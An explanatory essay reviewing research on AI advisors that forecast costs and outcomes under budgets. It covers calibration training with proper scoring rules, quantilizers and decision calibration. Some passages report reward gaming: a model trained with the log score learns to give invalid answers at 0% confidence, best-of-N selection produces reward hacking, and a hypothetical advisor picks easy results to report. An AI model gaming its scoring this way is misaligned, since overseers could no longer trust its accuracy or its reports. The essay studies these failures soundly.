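*TravelPlanner* (2024) tests whether AI can plan trips that satisfy a budget and other requirements, using a database of nearly four million records. GPT-4 succeeded on only 0.6% of the tasks. A plan has to satisfy all 13 constraints to pass, so most of the failures may have had nothing to do with money. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports that a system that divides the planning among several agents passed 36.8% of queries with at least five active constraints, compared with 2.1% for a standard agent.

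Scores have also risen on a harder test. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asks for trips planned to the minute, with itemized costs, and counts a plan as correct only if it has no errors. In January 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, got 35.0% of the travel plans right. In March Qwen (2026), the Alibaba team that runs the test, listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 61.5%. *HGM-Dual* (Paul, Quan and colleagues, 2026) raised an agent's score from 25.0% to 64.4% by improving only the instructions, tools and checks around its model, although it tuned these on tasks from the same benchmark.

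Those tests combine budgets with many other factors. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) isolates spending better by giving every action a price, such as 18 units for a keyword search and 260 for a deep research tool. Agents that called the tools directly gave a correct, supported answer within budget on only 3.9% to 24.0% of tasks. On questions that a cheap search could answer, one of Anthropic's Sonnet models exceeded the budget 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99%. GPT-5.4 often gave up early instead. When the researchers raised its budget from too little for deep research to more than enough, its use of the expensive option rose only from 0% to 3% of tasks. An advisor this insensitive to budgets would give the officer nearly the same answer at $150,000 as at $200,000.

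Showing a model its remaining budget helps somewhat. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a running display raised average success from 47.8% to 55.5% at the same budget of 10. Training helps too, though none of the rules that Lamb and colleagues tested made models keep to every budget. When a limit must hold, outside software that blocks any action over the limit is more dependable, and the finance office plays that role for the officer. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares systems that have such software with systems that only see the budget in their instructions.

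An advisor mainly has to forecast how many resources a plan will use, and Lin and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence on this. They recorded complete runs of four kinds of task, replayed each run up to some point, and asked the model for a range for the remaining resource use. One task was managing a warehouse for 24 simulated weeks, with limits on money, time and space. The best model's ranges contained the true value 50.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% for the worst models. In all 20 combinations of model and task, underestimates outnumbered overestimates. On runs that eventually failed, models still predicted that the task was feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used.

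Extending the spending rate so far often predicted total spending in the warehouse about as accurately as the model did. The officer can do this calculation herself. If the clinics have spent $150,000 by week eight, at that rate they will have spent $225,000 by week twelve.

Newer models may well do better than the five that Lin and colleagues tested. Training on the task also made a large difference. A small model trained on warehouse costs produced ranges that contained the true value 78.5% of the time. On a box-pushing puzzle, however, the ranges contained the true value only 47% of the time after the full training, and models trained on one task kept just 17% to 36% of their reward on another. An advisor for health campaigns would probably need to train on records of health campaigns.

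### Whether a cap makes a goal safe

An AI system with a small budget can still do serious harm, because a cap limits only what a plan uses. Suppose the county falsely tells 90,000 people by text that the vaccine will run out on Friday. The messages cost $40,000, the same as any other reminders, and may well bring more people in. They may also jam the emergency line and teach residents to ignore the county's next warning, harms that don't appear in the budget.

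Side effects therefore need separate limits. The officer could ask the advisor to forecast how many people would block the county's messages, and reject any plan with more than a 5% chance that at least 3,000 people would do so. She can set such limits only for harms that she or the advisor identifies.

Another approach is to limit how hard the system searches for a good plan. An advisor that drafts 1,000 plans and recommends the one with the highest forecast will tend to pick a plan whose forecast is too high, or one that succeeds in a way nobody intended. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found a similar pattern when a program solved mathematics problems by choosing the highest-scoring of several answers. As the program considered more answers, its accuracy rose at first and then fell, because the scoring model was flawed and a larger set of answers was more likely to include wrong ones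 that it scored highly.

Satisficing means accepting a plan that is good enough instead of seeking the best one. One objection is that a satisficing agent might build a system that maximizes, since doing so is a very effective way to reach a threshold. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a more exact version of satisficing by its researcher Jessica Taylor, who presented it at a 2016 workshop. Her version, called a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected benefit and picks at random from the top fraction q.

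This limits the damage from flaws that nobody has noticed. Choosing from the top fraction q can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so for any kind of harm,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution.

If one of 1,000 equally likely plans, of the sort health departments usually write, has a hidden flaw that would cause $10 million of harm, picking a plan at random gives an expected harm of $10,000. If the flaw also makes that plan look best, a system that always takes the top plan will choose it and cause the full $10 million of harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top 100 plans, so its expected harm is $100,000.

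The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If ordinary plans are already dangerous, ten times their expected harm could be a disaster. The guarantee also weakens over repeated choices. If a harm takes three bad choices in a row, the factor can grow from 10 to 1,000. It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer with current methods. An author at Forethought called training one an open problem when discussing Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, a proposal to train AI systems to value each additional dollar less than the one before.

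A practical method related to this idea has had modest results. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot-control models that chose among 75 candidate actions using imperfect scores. Choosing at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, raised the rate of safe completion by 8 to 9 percentage points from the 43.8% achieved without selection. Most of the gain disappeared when the choice was too random. No single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error.

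## Training a model to state honest probabilities

The advisor gives the mobile clinics a 15% chance of exceeding the officer's $200,000 limit. Suppose its evidence supports 30%. Whether training corrects the error depends on how developers grade the forecasts. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the true probability.

The two most common proper scoring rules are the Brier score, which Lee and colleagues used to grade the Freeciv forecasts, and the log score. If p is the stated probability of an event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

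Brier score = (p − y)²

log score = ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Unlike Brier scores, log scores are better when they are higher. They are negative, and the best ones are close to zero.

It takes only a little algebra to show that the true probability is the best report under the Brier score. If the event's true probability is q, the expected score for reporting p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

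The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. If the clinics really have a 30% chance of going over budget, reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, and reporting 15% gives 0.2325.

Some sensible-looking scores don't have this property. If developers graded the advisor on the gap between p and y without squaring it, an honest report of 30% would have an expected gap of 0.42, while a report of 0% would have an expected gap of 0.30. Training on that score would teach the advisor to round every probability to 0% or 100%.

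The Brier and log scores differ most on rare events. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of jamming the county's emergency line, and the advisor reports 0.1%. This error worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.00008, so training with that score would barely correct the error. It worsens the expected log score by 0.014, more than 170 times as much. The log score also has no lower limit, so an advisor that reports 0% for something that then happens gets a score of minus infinity. Developers usually prevent this by keeping forecasts slightly away from 0% and 100%.

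### Calibration and discrimination

A calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. In the example of the 100 counties, 45 would meet their vaccination targets if they all ran mobile clinics. An advisor that told every county its chance was 45% would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not tell a county short of nurses that its chance is 20%, or a well-staffed county that its chance is 70%.

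This advisor lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting as half. Always answering 45% gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The Brier score rewards both calibration and sharpness. A sharp forecast is close to 0% or 100%, such as 5% or 95% rather than 45%. An advisor that always answers 45% has an expected score of 0.2475, while one that answers 70% or 20%, depending on staffing, has 0.185 (lower is better). Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe the goal as forecasts that are as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated.

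Researchers often report calibration separately, as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort forecasts into groups by stated probability, usually ten groups, and compare each group's average forecast with how often the events happened. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. Suppose an advisor makes 100 forecasts. It gives 60 events a 20% chance, and 15 of them (25%) happen. It gives the other 40 an 80% chance, and 26 of them (65%) happen. The ECE is

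0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09

so the stated probabilities are off by nine percentage points on average. The advisor that always answers 45% has an ECE of zero, which is why the ECE means little without a measure of discrimination beside it.

### Why rewarding only correct answers encourages overconfidence

Much of the recent progress in AI reasoning comes from reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under this reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance gets 0, so the model learns to guess. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so it has no incentive to state that confidence accurately.

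In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. After training, the model answered 63% of the questions correctly but almost always stated a confidence above 90%. Its ECE was 0.37, the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer. On six other sets of questions, only about 30% of the answers it gave with 80% to 90% confidence were right.

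Their alternative, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), asks the model for an answer and a confidence p, and subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (p − c)²

The table shows the rewards for an answer that has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
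|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The model gets the highest average reward when it reports its honest probability. The reward also still favors finding the right answer, because the average reward for an honest report is the square of the chance that the answer is right. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, the average reward would be 0.64.

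That second incentive can fail if the log score replaces the Brier score. A model can give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated and earns a reward of 0. With the log score, an honest answer that has a 50% chance of being right earns an average of −0.19, which is less than the deliberately wrong answer earns. An honest answer needs about a 65% chance of being right to earn more than 0. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so the point for a correct answer always outweighs it. Damani and colleagues proved that any proper score works if the penalty gap between a right and a wrong answer has an upper limit and the reward for correctness is at least that large.

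They also built a small task to test whether models would learn to exploit this loophole. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer. When trained with the log score, it gave the invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but never right. When trained with the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. The loophole mattered little on HotpotQA, where the model trained with the log score still answered 59.5% of the questions correctly.

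An event forecaster has less opportunity to cheat in this way because someone else chooses the event. If the officer asks whether the clinics will exceed $200,000, the advisor can't substitute an easier question, so its developers can safely use the log score. But if the advisor chose which results to report, it could still cheat by filling the table with results that are almost certain not to happen.

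With the Brier version of RLCR, the model's accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, about the same as with the ordinary reward, and its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, since prompting the ordinary model to discuss its doubts before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.34.

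On the six unfamiliar sets of questions, the ECE was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with the ordinary reward. This is a large improvement, but a user would still get probabilities that are off by about 21 points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. The ECE can also be misleading. On one of the six sets, all the models were right about 90% of the time, so the ordinary model looked well calibrated even though it claims 85% to 100% confidence on everything.

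### Training on events that have already happened

The answer to a forecasting question may be months away, so developers avoid the wait by using past events and hiding the outcomes from the model. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether the Trump administration would officially announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on imports from India before March 1, 2026. The model gets summaries of news articles published by the question's cutoff date, January 15, reasons about them and states a probability. It does this eight times, and the forecasts differ because its output is partly random. A separate system, without access to the forecasts, uses later articles to determine what happened.

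The training program then scores each forecast and subtracts the group's average score. It makes the reasoning behind forecasts that scored above average more likely and the reasoning behind those that scored below average less likely. The table shows the calculation for a group of four forecasts of an event that happened, using Brier scores with a minus sign so that higher is better.

| Forecast | Score | Score minus the group's average |
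|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.81 | −0.285 |
| 20% | −0.64 | −0.115 |
| 30% | −0.49 | +0.035 |
| 60% | −0.16 | +0.365 |

The method depends on the model not knowing the outcome. Xu and colleagues distinguish two ways the outcome can leak. An input may contain later information, such as an article updated after the cutoff, or the model may have read about the event during its original training. In either case, the model learns to look up or recall answers, and its scores no longer measure how well it forecasts.

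A single outcome is also a poor guide to the right probability. In an example from Levy (2025), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, the correct forecast for rolling a six on a die is 1/6, but if a six comes up, the training favors whichever forecast was closest to 100%. These errors average out over many questions, but the number needed can be large. Levy tested the problem with school mathematics exercises whose answers lay between 25 and 75. He treated each answer as a percentage chance, drew a random yes or no from it, and trained a small model only on the draws. In one run the model learned almost as well as if it had seen the real answers, and in another it learned little.

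Levy's solution was to train on prediction-market prices instead of outcomes. A price of 17 cents for a contract that pays a dollar implies a probability of about 17%, which is a much less noisy target than a yes or no. He used 512 questions from Polymarket to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose forecasts were closer to market prices than those of the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5. However, a model trained to copy a market also learns the market's mistakes, and there are no market prices to train on for plans like the county's flu clinics.

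### How rescaling can distort the incentive

After subtracting the average, the original version of this training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), also divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so that every group has about the same influence. This is often harmless for mathematics problems, but for probabilities it can undo the effect of a proper scoring rule.

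Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening and the model makes two forecasts, 5% and 15%. Both are off by five percentage points, so training should favor neither. If the event happens, the 15% forecast scores 0.09 above the group's average and the 5% forecast scores 0.09 below it. If it doesn't happen, the 5% forecast scores 0.01 above the average and the 15% forecast scores 0.01 below it. The smaller effect occurs nine times as often, so the two cancel out on average.

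Dividing by the standard deviation turns these numbers into +1 or −1. The 5% forecast now gains 1 nine times out of ten and loses 1 the other time, averaging +0.8. The training therefore pushes the model toward 5%, and will push it toward 2% when the choice is between 2% and 5%. The rare cases where the event happens should count for much more because the error is bigger, but the rescaling removes that difference.

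Bereket and Leskovec showed in 2025 that this rescaling makes models overconfident on yes-or-no questions. In *ALPHABET* (2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues extended the mathematics to questions with several possible answers, where rescaling can shift probability in other directions too. They also trained the same model with and without rescaling, once using the Brier score and once using the log score. Both times, rescaling made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem. Developers can avoid it by leaving out the rescaling, as Turtel and colleagues did.

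### A comparison of five scoring rules

Every proper scoring rule has the same best answer, so in theory it shouldn't matter which one developers use. Turtel and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They used yes-or-no questions about politics, economics, business, science and sports, drawn from news between July 2024 and January 2026, with 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. They trained five copies of the model, changing only the reward.

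Besides the Brier and log scores, the study used the spherical score, which has a limited penalty like the Brier score, and two scores from the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%. Each model made five forecasts per test question.

| Reward used in training | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.725 |
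| Log | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.737 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score by more than chance would explain. Training with the Brier reward lowered it from 0.1861 to 0.1648. The events in the test happened 28.5% of the time, so a forecaster who knew nothing about the individual events and always answered 28.5% would have scored 0.204. The original model beat that score by 0.018 and the Brier-trained model beat it by 0.039, so training roughly doubled the model's advantage.

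The choice between the Brier and log rewards is less clear than the table suggests. Over three training runs with each, the log reward had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and kept its lead in calibration, with an average ECE of 0.043 against 0.066. A statistical model of the errors suggested a more lasting difference, with the Brier-trained model extracting more information from the news and the log-trained model making less erratic forecasts. An officer who can run the advisor only once might prefer the log version. If she can run it several times, she can reduce the noise herself by taking the median forecast. With five forecasts, this improved the Brier-trained model's score to 0.1610.

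Three of the five researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, a forecasting company whose software produced the questions, so those three have a commercial interest in showing that this kind of training works. The five researchers used one base model and one set of news questions. They did not tune the training separately for each reward, so Beta(8,8), for example, might have done better with other settings.

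### Correcting forecasts after training

Developers can also adjust the model's probabilities without retraining it. The simplest common method, temperature scaling, converts a probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides that by a constant T, and converts the result back. Developers pick the T that gives the best score on a set of questions with known outcomes. With T = 2, a forecast of 99% becomes 91%, 90% becomes 75%, and 10% becomes 25%.

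This adjustment takes little compute, and it works well when a model's forecasts are all too extreme to about the same degree. But it never moves a forecast of 50%, so it can't correct a model that leans toward "yes" on everything. Adding a constant to the log-odds can correct that. Neither adjustment changes the order of the forecasts, so neither can improve discrimination. If the advisor wrongly ranks the clinics above the reminders, it will still do so after either correction.

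Turtel and colleagues' training improved discrimination, raising the AUC from 0.725 to as much as 0.751. But they estimated that about 60% of the gain from the Brier and log rewards came from removing a general bias in the forecasts, which a simple correction might also have removed. They compared the trained models only with the uncorrected original, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required retraining.

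A more elaborate correction is to train a second model to estimate the chance that the first model's answer is right. Damani and colleagues found that this did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07 against 0.03. On mathematics it matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. On the six question sets other than HotpotQA, the second model's ECE was 0.24 or 0.33, depending on how it was trained, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. Any correction relies on past questions that resemble the new ones, and a county health department has few of those.

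### Current accuracy compared with people

The models in Turtel and colleagues' study work from articles selected for them, but Ye and colleagues trained the model GLM-4.5-Air to find its own. Their system, AlphaBet, searches a news archive, reads articles, runs calculations and then gives a probability for each possible outcome. It forecasts the same event on several dates, each time with access only to the news published by then, and gets a separate Brier reward for each forecast. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks.

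On a test of 230 later events, the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and the model's top choice was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. Assigning equal probability to every outcome would have scored 0.771. On a second test of 343 questions, the Brier score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. These scores sum the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so they are not comparable with Turtel and colleagues' figures.

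When the researchers gave the original and trained models the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better. When they kept the forecasting model the same and changed only which model had found the articles, the trained model's selection improved the score by 0.011 to 0.016. So most of the improvement came from turning evidence into better probabilities, and less from finding better evidence. AlphaBet and every other model compared still did worse than the crowd's forecasts on the first test.

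Specialized systems now do much better than this. ForecastBench, run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. In the institute's earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with an elaborate search for relevant news.

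Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had objected to earlier claims of parity. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out that the cited ranking covered only questions generated from data series, such as economic statistics, and that in April superforecasters still clearly led on questions from prediction markets. This objection is now much weaker, because by July Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. A better reason for caution is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

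*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from a test with current human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every AI system.

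### From single events to plans

Nearly all of this training and testing concerns single events, usually with a yes-or-no answer, but the officer needs a p10, a p50 and a p90 for each plan. An advisor could build these from a series of yes-or-no forecasts, as LawZero's predictor could, or developers could grade the whole distribution with a score such as the CRPS. ForecastBench planned to add questions about quantiles in the fall of 2026.

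Models can learn to produce distributions. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to generate random numbers from distributions described in the prompt. On types of distribution not seen in training, the typical error fell to between a half and a quarter of its previous size, though some models got worse at arithmetic. The advisor, however, has to learn the distribution of extra vaccinations from evidence, because nobody can describe it in the prompt in advance.

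The bigger gap is that Turtel and colleagues' data only has questions about what will happen, not about what would happen under each of several plans. Skill at the first kind of question may not carry over to the second. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but expected it to improve gradually.

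They also suggested a way to turn ordinary conditional forecasts into the interventional ones the officer needs. An AI system could compare the plans at each level of staffing, as in the example of the 100 counties, and do the same for every combination of other conditions, such as the severity of the flu season and the public's trust in doctors. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations for each plan, which is far too many to ask of a person but feasible for a machine. At least one company already does something similar, but according to Alexander no study has measured how well it works.

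## What calibrated probabilities do and do not guarantee

Suppose the advisor gave 200 counties a 15% chance that their clinic plans would go over budget, and 30 of the plans did. The advisor is perfectly calibrated at 15%. But 150 of the counties are urban, and only 12 of their plans (8%) went over, compared with 18 of the 50 rural plans (36%). A rural officer who relied on the 15% would face more than twice the risk she expected.

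Calibration is a property of groups of forecasts, so it guarantees nothing about any single forecast. A model can also be well calibrated across a large group but badly calibrated for a smaller group within it. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, found this in Laya, a model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. After temperature scaling, Laya's calibration error (ECE) on requests in Portuguese was 0.045 overall but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Part of the difference arises because ECE estimates tend to be too high for small groups.

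A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires the probabilities to be calibrated within every group on a list, but it doesn't cover groups left off the list. Meeting it takes a lot of data. For example, sorting counties by setting (urban or rural), size (three levels) and staffing (two levels) gives 12 groups. With ten ranges of probability in each group and 50 past campaigns in each range, the advisor's developers would need 6,000 campaigns.

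A calibrated probability can also leave the reason for the uncertainty unclear. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a 50% chance that a viewer of a Van Gogh painting will feel content and a 50% chance of sadness. The forecast is calibrated whether half the viewers are sure to feel content and half are sure to feel sad, or every viewer is torn. The officer would face the same ambiguity if the advisor gave each resident a 50% chance of accepting a shot at the van. She would need to find out where the willing residents live if half have already decided to accept, or what would sway people if everyone is undecided.

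### Forecasts that are good enough for a decision

Calibration does give users one useful guarantee. As *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) explains, someone who knows only the forecast can't do better on average than to act as though the stated probability were true, whatever she stands to gain or lose. The rural officer also knows that her county is rural, so the guarantee doesn't apply to her. It is also fairly weak, since it holds even for an advisor that forecasts the same average rate for every county.

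Full calibration is very hard to check when an advisor forecasts a whole outcome distribution. It requires that, across all the cases where the advisor states a certain distribution, the results follow that distribution. An advisor that divides the possible results into ten ranges and gives each a probability in steps of 10% can make 92,378 different forecasts, and checking them all would take many past cases of each.

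Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed a weaker requirement, decision calibration, which asks only that the forecasts give the right expected loss for the decisions people make with them. Suppose an advisor made these forecasts about 200 plans:

| Stated chance of an overrun | Plans | Overruns expected | Actual overruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 14 |
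| 16% | 100 | 16 | 12 |

Neither probability is calibrated. Suppose an overrun costs a county $10,000 in penalties unless it has arranged a $2,000 credit line in advance. The credit line is worth buying when the chance of an overrun is above 20%. Both forecasts are below that, so no county buys one. The forecasts imply 26 overruns and a total loss of $260,000, which is exactly what happens, so the errors don't matter for this decision.

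If the credit line costs $1,500, it is worth buying when the forecast is above 15%, so the second hundred counties buy it. The two hundred counties together expect to lose $250,000 but lose $290,000. They would have lost $260,000 if they had ignored the advisor and bought nothing. The same forecasts are decision calibrated for the first price but not the second. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a way to measure miscalibration by the payoff users lose by trusting the forecasts, which here is $30,000.

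In symbols, let p be the forecast, δ(p) the action that a user takes after seeing it, and ℓ the loss from a result and an action. Decision calibration requires

average of ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p)) = average of ℓ(Y, δ(p))

where Y is the actual result and Ŷ is a result drawn at random from the forecast. The equation has to hold for every loss function in a chosen set, combined with every decision rule that is best for some loss function in that set. Users whose losses are in the set then know their average loss in advance, and they can't reduce it by switching to another of those rules.

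Zhao and colleagues showed that if users choose between a limited number of actions, the data needed for decision calibration grows much more slowly with the number of possible outcomes than the data needed for full calibration. Their method also improved decisions based on models that classify skin lesions and everyday images. They warn that the guarantee holds on average, not for each individual decision, and that it doesn't cover users who combine the forecast with other information about the case.

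They also worked out which decisions the more common checks suit. Many developers check only whether a model's top answer is right as often as its confidence implies. This check is enough for a user who either accepts the top answer or declines to answer, but not for an officer who must weigh a small chance of a large overrun.

### Scoring the whole range

Scoring a forecast on a yes-or-no question can miss large errors in its range. Suppose two advisors forecast the number of flu cases in a county this winter. Both give an 80% chance of 2,000 cases. The first gives the remaining 20% to an outbreak of 5,000, and the second to an outbreak of 50,000. Both therefore give a 20% chance of more than 4,000 cases. If there are 2,000 cases, both get a Brier score of 0.04 on that question, although an officer who prepared for the second advisor's outbreak would have bought far too many supplies.

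The CRPS (continuous ranked probability score) catches the difference by adding up the Brier score over every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the stated probability that the result will be at most z, y is the actual result, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. In the example, each advisor has a squared error of 0.04 at every threshold between 2,000 and its larger outbreak. The first advisor's CRPS (lower is better) is 0.04 × 3,000 = 120 cases, and the second's is 0.04 × 48,000 = 1,920 cases.

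### Stronger models with worse ranges

The choice of score can reverse a comparison between models. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked up to 29 language models for five quantiles, from p10 to p90. They compared each model's average CRPS with its general capability, measured by an Epoch AI index. They report rank correlations, where +1 means more capable models always forecast better and −1 means they always forecast worse.

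In simulated games of Freeciv, the correlation between a model's capability and how well it forecast was +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. The reversal came from quantities that can grow quickly and then collapse, such as a civilization's treasury. In 91% of the games, the treasury fell at some point by more than 40% from its peak. More capable models still did somewhat better at the longest range when forecasting the number of technologies, which can't fall.

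To find the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public health measure slowed transmission. They gave the models 60 days of rising, unlabeled numbers and had them forecast up to 210 days ahead. For comparison, other series grew in a straight line before a similar drop.

| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
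| Straight-line growth with a drop | +0.61 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 periods of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Influenza, recent US seasons | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Influenza, 1919–1951 epidemics | +0.22 (not significant) |

The problem occurs when growth is faster than linear and then breaks. The straight-line series show that a crash alone doesn't cause it. More capable models detect faster-than-linear growth better and extend it further, which raises the p90 but hardly changes the p10, so the p90 is much too high when growth stops.

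The measles data is the best real-world evidence because it includes every usable measles season in US states from 1928 to 1962, 1,339 series in all. The researchers picked the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they knew that growth had broken. But the measles correlation is not very robust. At 16 weeks ahead, leaving out the three Mistral models shrinks it from −0.40 to a statistically insignificant −0.20.

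The influenza result, which matters most to the officer, is reassuring. Merrill and colleagues suggest that flu doesn't overshoot enough to cause the reversal. Even in the most explosive historical epidemics, the typical overshoot was only threefold. But the historical test included seven models, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

An experiment with Meta's Llama 3.1 suggests that both model size and later training contribute. It compared the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions, each before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the longest epidemic forecasts, this training made the CRPS at least ten times worse in 41% of the series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It did not have this effect on any straight-line series without a crash.

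Telling the models what the numbers measured had uneven effects. Naming the country and start date changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Similar labels removed the reversal for house prices and weakened it for measles and the simulated epidemics. They made no difference for hyperinflation, even though four of the models correctly described the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.6's response on Brazilian prices included the possibility that a currency reform would stop the inflation, but its forecast still followed the trend, with a p50 about seven million times too high.

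None of this was visible in yes-or-no scores. When Merrill and colleagues converted the same Freeciv forecasts into answers about whether a result would exceed the median, the correlation for the quantities prone to decline was +0.50, compared with −0.51 under the CRPS. In the measles data, the Brier score favored more capable models at all nine thresholds tested, which ranged from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the actual results. Most of the extra error therefore probably lay above those thresholds, at case counts that few states reached.

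For the quantities prone to decline, 39% of the results 210 turns ahead were above the stated p90, when only 10% should have been. More capable models came closer to 10% because their p90s were higher, but their CRPS was worse because some of those p90s were far too high. A hospital that must not run out of beds might still prefer their forecasts, while a county that pays for every unused dose would not.

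Results fell below the p10 almost equally often for stronger and weaker models, so a stronger model would probably not have fixed the long-range treasury forecasts that Lee and colleagues reported, where about half of the results fell below the p10.

The newest models in these tests were Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and stronger ones have come out since. An advisor would also normally have information about what its numbers describe. Still, a developer who checks an advisor only on yes-or-no questions could miss this problem.

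### Typed decision models

A typed decision model takes a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, without writing any text. For example, the officer could ask whether the clinics will cost under $150,000, between $150,000 and $200,000, or over $200,000. TypeSafe released Jev, the first commercial typed decision model, on September 15, 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 28 papers that appeared within nine days of the release. It found clear gains in speed and cost, but no evidence that the format itself makes answers more accurate than reading the same probabilities from an ordinary language model.

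TypeSafe says it trained Jev with "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" but has not published the reward, the data or the model's design. Laya's code is public, and its training combines a reward based on proper scoring rules with cross-entropy, the negative of the log score.

Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, describe a simpler method. They label the options A, B, C and so on, and give the question to an ordinary language model. Instead of letting it write an answer, they read the score s that it assigns to each letter as the next word. The probability of option k is then

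p(k) = exp(s(k)) / Σ exp(s(j))

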